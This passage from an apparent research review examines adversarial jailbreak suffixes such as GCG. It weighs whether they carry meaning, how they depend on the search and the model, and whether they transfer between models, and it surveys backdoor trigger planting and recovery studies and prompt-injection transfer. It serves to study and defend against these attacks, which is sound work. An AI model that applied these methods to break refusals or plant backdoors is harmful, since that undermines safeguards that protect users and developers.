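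But the optimized prompts also relied on tokens that are rare in the training data. The researchers suggest that a model may not have finished learning such tokens, which might give the search a stronger signal to follow. This fits poorly with the view that the tokens carry learned meaning, since the model has had few chances to learn what rare tokens mean.

The model also seems to process the two kinds of prompt differently. A simple classifier using only a few of the numbers in the last token's activation could tell optimized prompts from the originals with high accuracy, even though both led to similar replies. Surprisingly, the same method did little better than chance at separating ordinary prompts from random ones, which suggests that it was detecting more than strangeness. Setting the numbers most useful to the classifier to zero disturbed both kinds of prompt about equally, so whatever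 makes optimized prompts recognizable is apparently not what makes them work.

### Unnatural languages

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the strongest claim for meaning, and their title deliberately echoes the image study. They define an unnatural language as text that looks like noise to people but that models can still understand. Their search looks for a string x from which a model can recover an ordinary passage S:

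maximize log p(S | x, task)

Each task is an instruction such as "translate x into natural language", and the search sums this quantity over several tasks and two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. It starts from the shuffled words of S with exclamation marks scattered among them, and swaps one token at a time, much as GCG does.

The researchers then gave models the unnatural passage followed by a question in plain English. One test used made-up facts about entities that don't exist, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The other used 100 easy arithmetic word problems, where picking out a keyword isn't enough. The shuffled starting text served as a control. These are the average scores of five models that took no part in the search, including GPT-4o:

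| Version of the passage | Made-up facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Unnatural | 80% | 54% |

The search clearly added something that models could use, including models other than the two it ran on. But in the control, models answered over half of the factual questions from shuffled words, so a good part of the "unnatural language" is the original vocabulary in the wrong order.

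Duan and colleagues' analysis of individual tokens fits this view. When they deleted tokens one by one, those also found in the original passage generally mattered more than the others. As the model processed the question, its representation of the unnatural passage also moved closer to that of the original, most sharply at the words relevant to the answer. The researchers conclude that models filter out the noise and use context to infer how the remaining words fit together. They add that the same string might not function like its natural version in an unrelated context.

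The second half of the study most closely resembles the image experiment. The researchers took 1,000 instructions with high-quality answers, replaced only the instructions with unnatural versions, and fine-tuned three base models on the result. A judge compared their replies with those of models fine-tuned on the ordinary instructions. The models trained on unnatural instructions won 49.8% of the comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B, where 50% would mean equal quality.

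That sounds remarkable, but a base model can learn to behave like an assistant from good answers alone. The researchers included controls for this, with random tokens as instructions or no instructions at all. Those models did much worse in the head-to-head comparisons. On a broad benchmark of questions with known answers, the gap was often small:

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Unnatural | None | Random tokens |
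|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.499 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.627 |

When trained without instructions, the two smaller models scored within about four points of what they scored when trained with ordinary instructions. Only the largest model gained much from instructions, and it gained nearly as much from unnatural ones as from ordinary ones.

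The parallel with images is therefore looser than the title suggests. In the image experiment, the labels were wrong by human standards, so the new classifier could only have learned anything true from the hidden patterns. Here, the answers were correct and in plain English, and the search built the instructions from the original words, so a model could learn from both without any hidden meaning.

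Another result is harder to explain by leftover vocabulary. Models fine-tuned on unnatural versions of arithmetic problems solved 31.8% of new unnatural problems on average, compared with 20.6% for models fine-tuned on the ordinary versions. So unnatural text has regularities that a model can learn. These may come from the search rather than from language, because the same search produced both the training and test problems, and the models may have become better at ignoring the patterns it introduces.

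### From usable text to working attacks

These studies establish that a model can get information out of text that people can't read, but an adversarial suffix doesn't necessarily work by conveying information. Duan and colleagues selected strings because models could turn them back into a sentence, while GCG's loss doesn't require that a suffix can be decoded. Evil twins are an intermediate case, since the search only matches replies, but the target replies are those that one particular meaningful prompt would get.

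Universal suffixes also differ from evil twins because they work on requests about many unrelated subjects. An evil twin of a question about stars can contain pieces of words about stars, but any content in a universal suffix would have to be general, such as a format, a tone or a fictional frame.

In *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) appended the same adversarial suffix to different prompts and found that the replies shared recognizable characteristics, as they would if the suffix conveyed an instruction about how to answer. They also searched for suffixes that captured a general feature of the replies in a harmless dataset, and found that some of these suffixes broke refusal too. These findings are more relevant than the findings about twins because they concern attacks.

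A suffix might get past refusal because it works as a request for a certain style of reply, or it might get past refusal in some other way and produce the shared style as a side effect. If requesting a style were enough, the same request in plain words should have a similar effect inside the model, but the formatting directives among Ben-Tov and colleagues' controls were less dominant than GCG suffixes. GCG suffixes therefore seem to have an effect that a formatting request in plain English doesn't.

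One recent method shows how a suffix could have a specific effect without containing any message. Researchers often push a model towards some behaviour by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its activations. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) keeps GCG's search but replaces its loss with the squared difference between the activations a suffix produces and those the steering vector would produce, measured at the chat-template tokens over four layers. A 20-token suffix can then reproduce the vector's effect on the reply without anyone editing the activations.

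A defender of the meaning view could answer that this is all "meaning to the model" amounts to, because a word also works by producing certain activations. But then the view adds nothing to the previous section's account. To be a separate claim, it has to include the idea that the model learned what these tokens stand for and that the suffix exploits this knowledge. Rakotonirina and colleagues' substitution test would be one way to check. If a suffix contains keywords, replacing them with near-synonyms should leave the attack working, while replacing them with unrelated tokens should break it.

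### Which features suffixes activate

Researchers can also look inside the model for concepts that a suffix activates. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents an activation using a few features out of many thousands. Researchers can often label a feature from the texts that activate it. If separate searches kept producing strings that activate the same features, the strings might share a meaning despite having no words in common.

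In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) took suffixes from GCG and from BEAST, an attack that searches without gradients, and listed the most active features for each suffix. They compared the lists with the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Suffixes scored 0.36 on average with one another and 0.09 with random text. For two lists of 100 features, 0.36 means about 53 in common and 0.09 about 17. They conclude that attacks converge on a shared set of features, and offer this as the reason suffixes transfer between models.

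The comparison that matters is missing from that conclusion, although the figures are in the paper's appendix. Random texts also resemble one another, with an average score of 0.33, or about 50 features in common out of 100. These are the results for GCG:

| Autoencoder's model | Two suffixes | Two random texts | A suffix and a random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Llama-8B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
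| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Llama was the only model on which suffixes had more in common with each other than random texts did. BEAST gave the same pattern. So the fourfold difference shows that suffixes and random texts are two distinguishable kinds of text, each about equally uniform, but not that attacks converge unusually strongly.

Saiyed and colleagues don't describe how they made the random text, so it is unclear what distinguishes the two kinds. If the random text consisted of ordinary sentences, the low overlap could just reflect the difference between prose and gibberish. A proper control would be gibberish with the same length and mixture of punctuation, code fragments and rare tokens, or better still, suffixes from failed searches. The researchers also don't say what the shared features represent. Two suffixes could share dozens of features because both contain brackets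 and broken words.

Scherbakov and colleagues avoid that last problem because they measured GCG's effect along named directions. But they had chosen all 1,036 for their relevance to AI safety and alignment, so the directions that shifted most were likely to have names that seemed related to a jailbreak.

Some individual results still look like translations of the gibberish. Two of the three largest shifts in Qwen3-8B were towards going along with hypothetical framings and towards fulfilling harmful requests written in cipher. These shifts could be read as signs that the model takes the gibberish for a signal that the request is only hypothetical, or for a code.

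The rest of the list makes this unlikely. Qwen's ten largest shifts were all between 0.16 and 0.20 in cosine similarity, and nine peaked at the same layer. Each contrasts a way of holding firm with a way of giving in. The 1,036 directions also overlap heavily. In Qwen, six underlying directions carry 64% of their combined squared length. A single movement from refusing to complying would therefore show up under many names at once, and the names would be weak evidence of what the suffix means. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten largest shifts include one from inclusive to exclusive design and one from guilt to innocence, neither of which is a plausible meaning for a jailbreak.

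The size of the shift doesn't predict success well either. The largest shift was almost identical in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, at about 0.15, but the suffixes succeeded on 9.8% of requests in Gemma and 38.1% in Llama. Similarity scores may not be strictly comparable across models, but the figures raise the possibility that much of the shift comes from adding any strange text. Scherbakov and colleagues compared attacked requests with bare requests, not with requests followed by a random suffix, the control Arditi and colleagues used for the refusal direction. Their steering results do show that some of these directions affect compliance in Qwen and Llama, but not that the directions are labeled correctly.

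### Whether feature tools work on gibberish

All of this assumes that a feature means the same thing in gibberish as in ordinary prose. That assumption needs checking, because researchers use ordinary text both to train autoencoders and to label their features.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a much milder change, paraphrasing, in five small open models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each sentence was paraphrased. If features track meaning, most should survive. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap across layers to 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B's autoencoders and 0.37 for GPT-2's. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the averages were 0.54 and 0.13, or roughly 14 and 5 shared features out of 20. In GPT-2's worst layer, the overlap after rephrasing was only 0.05.

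In one example, the active features for a request about growing a pathogen concerned pathogens. After a change of wording, the active features concerned workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

The autoencoder is only partly responsible for this, because the model itself may respond differently to a paraphrase. In the GPT-2 experiments, 21% of the single-synonym changes altered the model's next-token prediction. Ladner and Althoff therefore measured how far the autoencoder's output could differ from the activation it was supposed to reproduce, and found large gaps that grew in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder to withstand such changes cut the largest possible error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay active.

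These results come from fluent paraphrases, and the study did not test gibberish. Autoencoder features are probably less reliable on gibberish because it is much less like the text autoencoders are trained on. The results still make an overlap of 0.36 between suffixes very hard to interpret, since two sentences with the same meaning can score well above or below that, depending on the model.

Saiyed and colleagues' own experiments provide more direct evidence about harmful requests and suffixes. They replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, mainly to test this as a defence. A perfect reconstruction would have changed nothing. But with no suffix, the share of harmful requests that Gemma-2-9B answered fell from 29.6% to 1.8%, while for Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 18.8% to 26.1%. The reconstruction evidently loses or distorts something that affects refusal.

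Passing activations through the autoencoder affects suffixes even more. On Gemma-2-9B, suffixes optimized on the unmodified model succeeded 77.3% of the time without the autoencoder and 9.2% of the time with it. One explanation is that these suffixes depend largely on parts of the activation that the features leave out. In that case, no list of features, however well labelled, would be enough to explain what the suffix means to the model. The other is that the suffixes are so finely tuned to one model's exact numbers that almost any disturbance breaks them, and we would expect a meaningful instruction to be less fragile.

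## The view that suffixes mainly reflect the search method and the model attacked

Saiyed and colleagues disabled most suffixes just by passing activations through an autoencoder. That fragility fits a more sceptical view, that a suffix's wording reflects the search and the model attacked and reveals very little about refusal. GCG accepts any string that lowers its loss on one model, and the string it returns may depend on its starting point, the random swaps it sampled and the target the attacker chose.

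The number of possible suffixes makes this view plausible. There are roughly 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes. If only one in 10^60 worked, there would still be 10^30 working suffixes, and a 500-step search would return whichever one it happened to reach.

If this view is right, changing details that have nothing to do with refusal should change what the search finds and how often it succeeds. And when researchers have trained a model to respond to a known string with a particular behaviour, a search for strings that cause that behaviour should often find other ones.

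### Seed, position and model

The random seed seems to affect individual suffixes more than an attack's overall success rate. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran each attack ten times with different seeds, and the success rates had standard deviations of only two to five percentage points. But the 1,200 suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues made with one algorithm on one model ranged from nearly useless on other requests to working on 60% of them. Some of that variation may come from the different requests the suffixes were optimized on, but a researcher who analysed just one suffix could still easily pick an unrepresentative one.

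The starting text and the tokenizer also affect the result. In the evil-twin experiments, searches that began from a fluent guess kept fragments of it. A search can only return tokens on its candidate list. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which compares methods for finding hidden trigger words, leaves one method out of a test because the trigger, "mb", was not on that method's list.

The effect of position varies by model. Eddoubi and colleagues found that placing the tokens before rather than after the request made a large difference on Qwen and Mistral but a small one on three other models: 10% against 11% on a DeepSeek model, 35% against 40% on Llama-2, and 83% against 91% on Vicuna. They also moved finished strings to the other side of the request without optimizing them again. For strings optimized as prefixes on Vicuna, counting an attack as successful if it worked in either position raised the success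 rate from 83% to 99%. In all other cases where they attacked the model used in the search, the gain was nine points or less. Any second attempt would help somewhat, and the combined rate doesn't show how many strings still worked after the move. That number would be more useful, because a string that carried a message of its own should usually still work after being moved.

The choice of model makes a much larger difference. The same suffix attack succeeded on 11% of requests to the DeepSeek model and 94% of requests to Mistral. *Claudini* (2026) compares search algorithms on five models. GCG's average loss was 1.78 on Gemma-2-2B, the lowest of the five, and 7.62 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Losses are not strictly comparable between models with different tokenizers, however. Ben-Tov and colleagues did most of their tracing on Gemma-2-2B, so the most detailed account of how suffixes work comes from a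 model on which GCG does unusually well.

Published success rates disagree even for a single model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists five figures for GCG on Llama-2-7B on the same benchmark: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. Some of this spread probably comes from comparing different things, such as universal and tailored suffixes, for which Zou and colleagues' own rates on this model differed widely. The two studies of internal features discussed earlier put GCG's success on Gemma-2-9B at 9.8% and 77.3%. Because the model was the same in each comparison, differences like these must come from the search, the requests, the judge or the settings, rather than from how the model computes refusal.

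### Reaching the target without getting an answer

A search can produce a compliant opening and still fail as an attack. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) optimized a universal suffix on 25 harmful requests for Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Both models complied, but on subjects nobody had asked about, such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. The replies averaged 0.049 and 0.026 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, even for the requests used in the search. The same procedure scored 0.28 on new requests to Llama-3.1-8B.

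Zou and colleagues restated the request in the target to keep suffixes from changing the subject, but on these Qwen models the search apparently still produced suffixes that did so more readily than ones that overcame refusal. Tracing how such a suffix works would explain how it diverts Qwen from the request, but not how Qwen's refusal fails.

Tan and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, 93.3% of replies contained no stock refusal, but GPT-4o judged only 62.6% harmful. On Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%. The other replies without a stock refusal may have changed the subject, made no sense, or begun to comply and then backed out, but the two rates don't distinguish these cases. A variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse swap at random raised the share of Llama's replies without a stock refusal to 73.6%, but the share judged harmful stayed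 about the same.

### Which tokens an attack needs

If a suffix were largely an accident of the search, many of its tokens might be unnecessary. Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, tested this by learning a weight between 0 and 1 for each token during the search. They deleted tokens with low weights and restored them if the loss went up. On two Llama-2 models and Vicuna, this removed an average of less than one token from a 20-token suffix (4.1%) and about two from a 30-token suffix (7.5%). In the most extreme case, a suffix shrank from 30 tokens to 18.

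Average attack success was 77% with and without the deletions for the shorter suffixes, and fell from 81% to 78% for the longer ones. The test used 50 requests per model and measured success by phrase matching, so the three-point drop means little.

Nearly every token therefore contributes something, which is evidence against suffixes being mostly filler. But a token may be necessary only because GCG chose the other 19 to work with it, not because it means anything itself. The deletion rule also depends only on the loss, so it identifies the tokens that make the affirmative opening more likely, which may not be the ones that prevent refusal.

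One result fits the view that suffixes carry meaning. Mu and colleagues report that punctuation and function words tended to get low weights, while words with more content got high ones. But Melamed and colleagues found that the most influential token in an optimized prompt was most often a punctuation mark, so the pattern may not hold generally.

### Planted triggers

When a search finds an ordinary suffix that works, it is hard to tell whether the suffix reveals the cause of the failure, because nobody knows the cause in advance. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known cause. They fine-tune a model on examples that pair a particular string, the trigger, with a particular behaviour, so that the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. This hidden response is called a backdoor or trojan. Other researchers, who don't know the trigger, search for strings that produce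 the behaviour and then compare what they find with the trigger.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, which did this on a large scale. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Competitors saw all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The results come from the smaller of two versions of the model, which had 1.4 billion parameters.

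Both of the competition's scores used BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. One score compared the model's output with the target text. The other, recall, compared the submitted triggers with the planted ones:

recall = average over planted triggers of (best BLEU match among the submitted triggers)

The winning entry, a version of GCG, scored 0.987 on output and 0.167 on recall. Its strings produced the target almost every time but hardly resembled the planted triggers. Recall measures average overlap, so 0.167 doesn't mean that the entry got one trigger in six right. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 through chance matches.

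The original GCG code scored 0.068 on output and 0.109 on recall. Improvements to the code made the search succeed nearly always, but brought it hardly any closer to the planted triggers.

Maloyan and colleagues also tried other objectives meant to single out the planted triggers, but none did. Many planted triggers were not local optima, meaning small changes to them made the target text more probable. A search that follows the loss would move away from such a trigger even if it started there. In the final-round models, the planted triggers were local optima more often, but not consistently.

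Ordinary text can give a similar result. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) takes the second part of a story passage and uses GCG to find preceding text that makes it probable. In the two examples for the baseline model, GCG found gibberish with losses of 10.11 and 12.99, compared with 11.55 and 17.22 for the real first parts. If the loss is summed over the second part, as in GCG, the gibberish made the second part about 4 times and about 70 times more probable than the real first part did.

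### A trigger that disables refusal

The triggers in a 2024 competition more closely resembled jailbreak suffixes, because they disabled refusal in general. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five copies of Llama-2-7B to be harmless, but poisoned a quarter of the training data so that each copy would comply with any harmful request ending in its own secret trigger. Twelve teams submitted a string for each model. A separate reward model scored the replies, and more harmful replies received lower scores.

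These are the scores for the winning team. The last column is the drop caused by the team's string divided by the drop caused by the planted trigger.

| Model | No string | Planted trigger | Winning team's string | Share of the planted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | 66% |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | 98% |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | 123% |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | 91% |

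In four of the five models, the winning team found a string with at least 90% of the planted trigger's effect, though its string for model 2 contained part of the trigger. In model 1, nobody found a string nearly as strong as the trigger, so a search can't always find an equally good substitute.

Model 4 is the most instructive case because two teams searched in different ways and so found unrelated strings for the same backdoor. One team recovered the planted trigger exactly, a readable phrase about apple juice. It compared the five models' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens on entry to the model, and looked for tokens whose vectors differed most between copies. This worked because training on the trigger had shifted those vectors. The winning team used gradients to search for a string that made the model's usual refusal message less probable. Its string shared no token with the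 planted phrase and produced more harmful replies.

The team that recovered the phrase also recovered all of a second trigger except its final exclamation mark, partly by guessing which English words would complete the fragments. The organizers had hinted that some triggers were readable. Someone studying a suffix normally has neither such a hint nor a set of sister models.

### Trigger recovery in 2025 and 2026

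Later researchers have recovered triggers more often, mostly by relying on something other than open search. Maloyan's 2026 thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attributes the low recall of 2023 to the enormous number of possible strings and suggests that the gap between working triggers and true ones grows with model size. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) criticizes several earlier methods because nobody had shown that they find the true trigger.

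Short triggers in text classifiers are the easiest to find, since a classifier has only a few possible outputs. In *CSO-LLM*, several methods found the one-token trigger "mb" in some settings, but most did badly on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". On one Qwen3-4B classifier task, a rival method scored 10 out of 10 on the single token but 5 and 8 out of 30 on the longer trigger.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find backdoor triggers in text-generating models without searching the whole vocabulary. The researchers first prompt the model with only the chat-template tokens that come before a user's message. In response, backdoored models often reproduce parts of the data that trained the backdoor, including the trigger. The researchers collect 510 such outputs, extract the strings that recur, and score each string by how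 it affects attention, how predictable it makes the output, and how far it moves the output from normal. They then test the ten best candidates.

This produced a working trigger for 36 of 41 models with a fixed output, and no false alarms on 13 clean models. Another six models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The method recovered most or all of the trigger for four of these, found nothing for one, and found a string for the last that worked but did not resemble the planted trigger.

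*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for tokens that stand out in the fine-tuned weights instead of searching for strings. On a model with 360 million parameters, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger in 11 of 12 runs. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the basic version of the method ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th, and nobody ran the improved version at that size.

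| Test | Models | Method | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 challenge | One, 1.4B parameters | Gradient search | Overlap of 0.17; chance gives 0.14–0.17 |
| 2024 competition | Five, 7B | Various searches, comparison between models | One trigger exactly, one nearly |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed output | 41, from 270M to 14B | Leaked data, then scoring | Working trigger for 36 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | Six, about 4B and 8B | Leaked data, then scoring | Most or all of the trigger for four |
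| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | 360M, 12 runs | Reading weights | One trigger token in 11 |

A string can also be close in meaning to a backdoor's trigger without setting off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama-2-7B model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of the top suggestions worked. The searches of 2023 had the opposite result, finding strings that worked but gave no clue to the trigger. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, which uses a model's internals to look for meaningful triggers such as a particular year, succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

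The planted trigger is also not the only "right answer." Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token picked at random from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words the attacker had never used as triggers could also produce harmful replies.

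Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, report figures that support the same conclusion. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests containing a random string. Without the string, the model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests. When the researchers instead reworded the requests to fit a particular sentence pattern not used in that training, it failed to refuse 30%. They don't report how often a model without the backdoor fails to refuse the reworded requests, so the rewording alone may account for some of the increase.

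Training a model on one trigger therefore seems to make it respond to a wider set of strings. Some of the "wrong" answers in the recovery tests may belong to that set. This makes the searches look better, but it also supports the sceptic's main point that one working string is a poor guide to what caused the behaviour.

### Larger, newer and reasoning models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and much of it from Llama-2 and Vicuna, both released in 2023. The few tests on larger and newer models suggest that standard GCG is much less effective on them.

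Tan and colleagues ran GCG directly on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. GPT-4o judged 4.0% of the model's replies harmful on a standard set of requests and 12.3% on harmful coding requests. The rates for the two much smaller models on the standard set were 62.6% and 39.9%. They conclude that larger models are harder to attack because their loss has a more complicated shape, which makes good suffixes harder to find. The comparison can't establish this, since the three models come from different developers and only one of them reasons at length. A reasoning model can also assess the request after the first few words of its output, which are all that the usual target controls.

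Their search was also small, trying 100 swaps at each of 200 steps, or 20,000 in total, compared with 256,000 in the original settings. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak search rather than a robust model. In the *Mask-GCG* experiments, GCG with 20-token suffixes succeeded on 58% of requests to Llama-2-7B, while I-GCG, a refined version, succeeded on all of them.

The evidence on other recent models is mixed. *Sockpuppetting* reports that GCG did about as well as the bare request on Gemma and Llama-3.1, but acknowledges that its version of GCG may have stopped too early. Other researchers got a moderate number of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B. On the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the search produced compliant replies on the wrong subject.

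Outsiders can't run GCG on closed models because it needs gradients, so the only evidence for these models comes from strings optimized on other models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working on a task. Strings optimized for single tasks succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B, the model used in the search. Without further optimization, they succeeded 24.7% of the time on Qwen3-32B and 24.4% on Qwen3-235B. The rate was slightly lower, 21.7%, on the version of Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning. It was below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025 and since superseded.

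These figures don't show how well a direct search on the larger models would work, and following a hidden instruction is a different failure from answering a harmful request. But the figures give no reason to expect suffixes made on a small model to reveal much about the strongest models.

### Many strings, one effect

Researchers who study how refusal works have a good reply to part of the sceptical case, which is that strings that look nothing alike can have the same effect inside a model. If they do, the variety of suffixes doesn't support the sceptical view.

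Backdoors offer some support for this. Iwahana and colleagues trained models with pairs of triggers that disable refusal, including inserted strings, literary styles and sentence patterns. For each trigger, they averaged the change it caused in the last token's activation:

change = average of (activation with trigger − activation without trigger)

They then compared the changes caused by the two triggers in each pair. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two literary styles. For triggers of different kinds, such as a nonsense string and Shakespearean English, it was still between 0.6 and 0.8. When the researchers trained a model to refuse despite one trigger, the other trigger largely stopped working. Training against a trigger for a different behaviour, negative sentiment, had little effect on the other trigger,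 so further training alone doesn't explain the result.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors* reports that triggers make a model's representations of harmful prompts resemble those of harmless ones, much as Arditi and colleagues found for an adversarial suffix. One team in the 2023 challenge found that a search for one target's trigger went much faster if it started from the planted trigger for a different target. The two texts had nothing in common, so the triggers evidently shared something other than their wording.

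This reply answers most of the findings about seeds, starting points and unrecovered triggers. If a suffix works by pushing activations away from refusal, there is no reason to expect only one string to work, and failing to find a planted trigger does not count against the mechanism. These findings count more against the view that suffixes carry meaning, unless the alternative strings also share a meaning.

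The reply also has limits. Iwahana and colleagues compared the two planted triggers with a GCG suffix on 16 requests where all three led to nearly the same answer. The two triggers' effects on the activations resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's effect. Two strings can therefore lead to nearly the same answer through noticeably different internal changes, so similar answers don't establish a shared mechanism. The sample is small, though, and the two triggers may have been unusually similar because they came from the same training run.

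Some agreement between suffixes may also come from optimizing the same loss, so strings found with a different objective would be better evidence. The winning team's string for model 4 in the 2024 competition would be a good candidate, because its search reduced the probability of a refusal message instead of aiming for "Sure, here is".

A shared effect also doesn't account for the suffixes that got Qwen to talk about Marvel characters, because those reached the target without getting a harmful request answered. Nor can it make up for the lack of evidence about larger models. Researchers can compare the internal effects of thousands of suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, but they have very few working suffixes for a model where the search rarely succeeds.

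## Whether transfer between models shows a shared flaw

GCG uses one model's weights to build a suffix, so there is no obvious reason why the suffix should work on a second model, which has different weights and often a different vocabulary and developer. If it defeats the second model's refusals too, the two models probably share a weakness, whereas a suffix that works only on the model used in the search probably exploits a quirk of that model.

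A shared weakness could have several causes, though. Most safety training might leave the same gap, or models might represent text in similar ways because they learned from similar data. The two models might also be closely related, since developers often start from another model's weights or train on another model's replies. We can learn little about language models in general from a prompt that transfers between related models, or from one that succeeds on a model that readily answers harmful requests without any attack.

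### The 2023 claim and its replication

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models. Many researchers came to think of GCG suffixes as highly transferable. But Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so suffixes from Vicuna may have worked on GPT-3.5 partly because the two models were related.

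Meade and colleagues tested the claim on 13 open models. They optimized three suffixes on each of three sets of source models from the original study: Vicuna-7B alone, two Vicuna models together, and two Vicuna models with two Guanaco models. They then measured how much the suffixes raised the success rate over the requests alone. On the six preference-trained models, two each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, the average gain was close to zero for all three sets.

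Suffixes made only on Vicuna models transferred to Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, and those from two of the three sources had some success on MPT-7B-Chat. None of these three targets is preference-trained. But the suffixes didn't transfer to every model without preference training, with exceptions including OpenChat-3.5-7B.

Meade and colleagues then repeated part of the original experiment, using the same 500 search steps and phrase-matching judge and again reporting the best suffix. Their success rates on Guanaco-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and the two Vicuna models were similar to the published ones. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They found no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which the original study did not report transfer results. They conclude that the two studies disagree mainly because theirs covers a wider range of models.

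The search had also used three of the four open models in that replication, Guanaco-7B and the two Vicunas, so only MPT-7B-Chat tested transfer to a new model. The 2023 evidence for transfer between open models was therefore weaker than it looked, even though the numbers were reproducible.

Meade and colleagues also optimized suffixes on the preference-trained models themselves, using one or two models as the source. They tried nine sources, and none produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed even on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. However, many of these suffixes barely worked on their own source. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the average gain was four percentage points. Of three suffixes optimized on both Llama 2 models together, two got no harmful answers from either. We can't use a suffix that fails on its own source to test whether other models share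 that source's weakness, so these results mostly show how hard the search was.

### Preference training and plain fine-tuning

Meade and colleagues tested how much the kind of safety training matters by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-2-7B in three ways. They trained one model on Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies, another on an instruction dataset with a few hundred safety examples added, and a third on examples that a language model had written under human guidelines. All three refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models.

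After only 100 search steps, the suffixes' success rate had risen by at least 40 percentage points on each of the other three models but had not risen on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers also collected suffixes from 21 sources and measured the best transfer to each model. It was high for some fine-tuned models, including the one trained on a few hundred safety examples, and almost zero for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

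This comparison is more informative than most because all four models were trained from the same pretrained model. Something in the later training of Llama-2-7B-Chat made any weakness left by pretraining much harder to exploit. Training on that model's replies transferred its tendency to refuse but not its resistance to suffixes.

But preference optimization may not be the reason. In one comparison that isolates its effect, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, once with plain fine-tuning and once with preference optimization. GCG broke both versions about equally fast and equally often. The researchers suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for preference optimization to work properly.

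The pattern also fails in a study by Ball and colleagues. Of their four models, Qwen2.5-3B was the easiest to attack with suffixes, even though its developers had used preference optimization. Vicuna-13B, which had only plain fine-tuning, was harder to attack. The cause of the well-established resistance of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling is still uncertain.

### The best suffix and the average suffix

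Transfer was not rare in *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. Of 50 suffixes generated on Llama-2, the best worked on 92% of harmful requests to that model. The 50 also included suffixes that worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5. The paper describes GCG suffixes as "inherently universal and transferable", even when the search used one model and one request.

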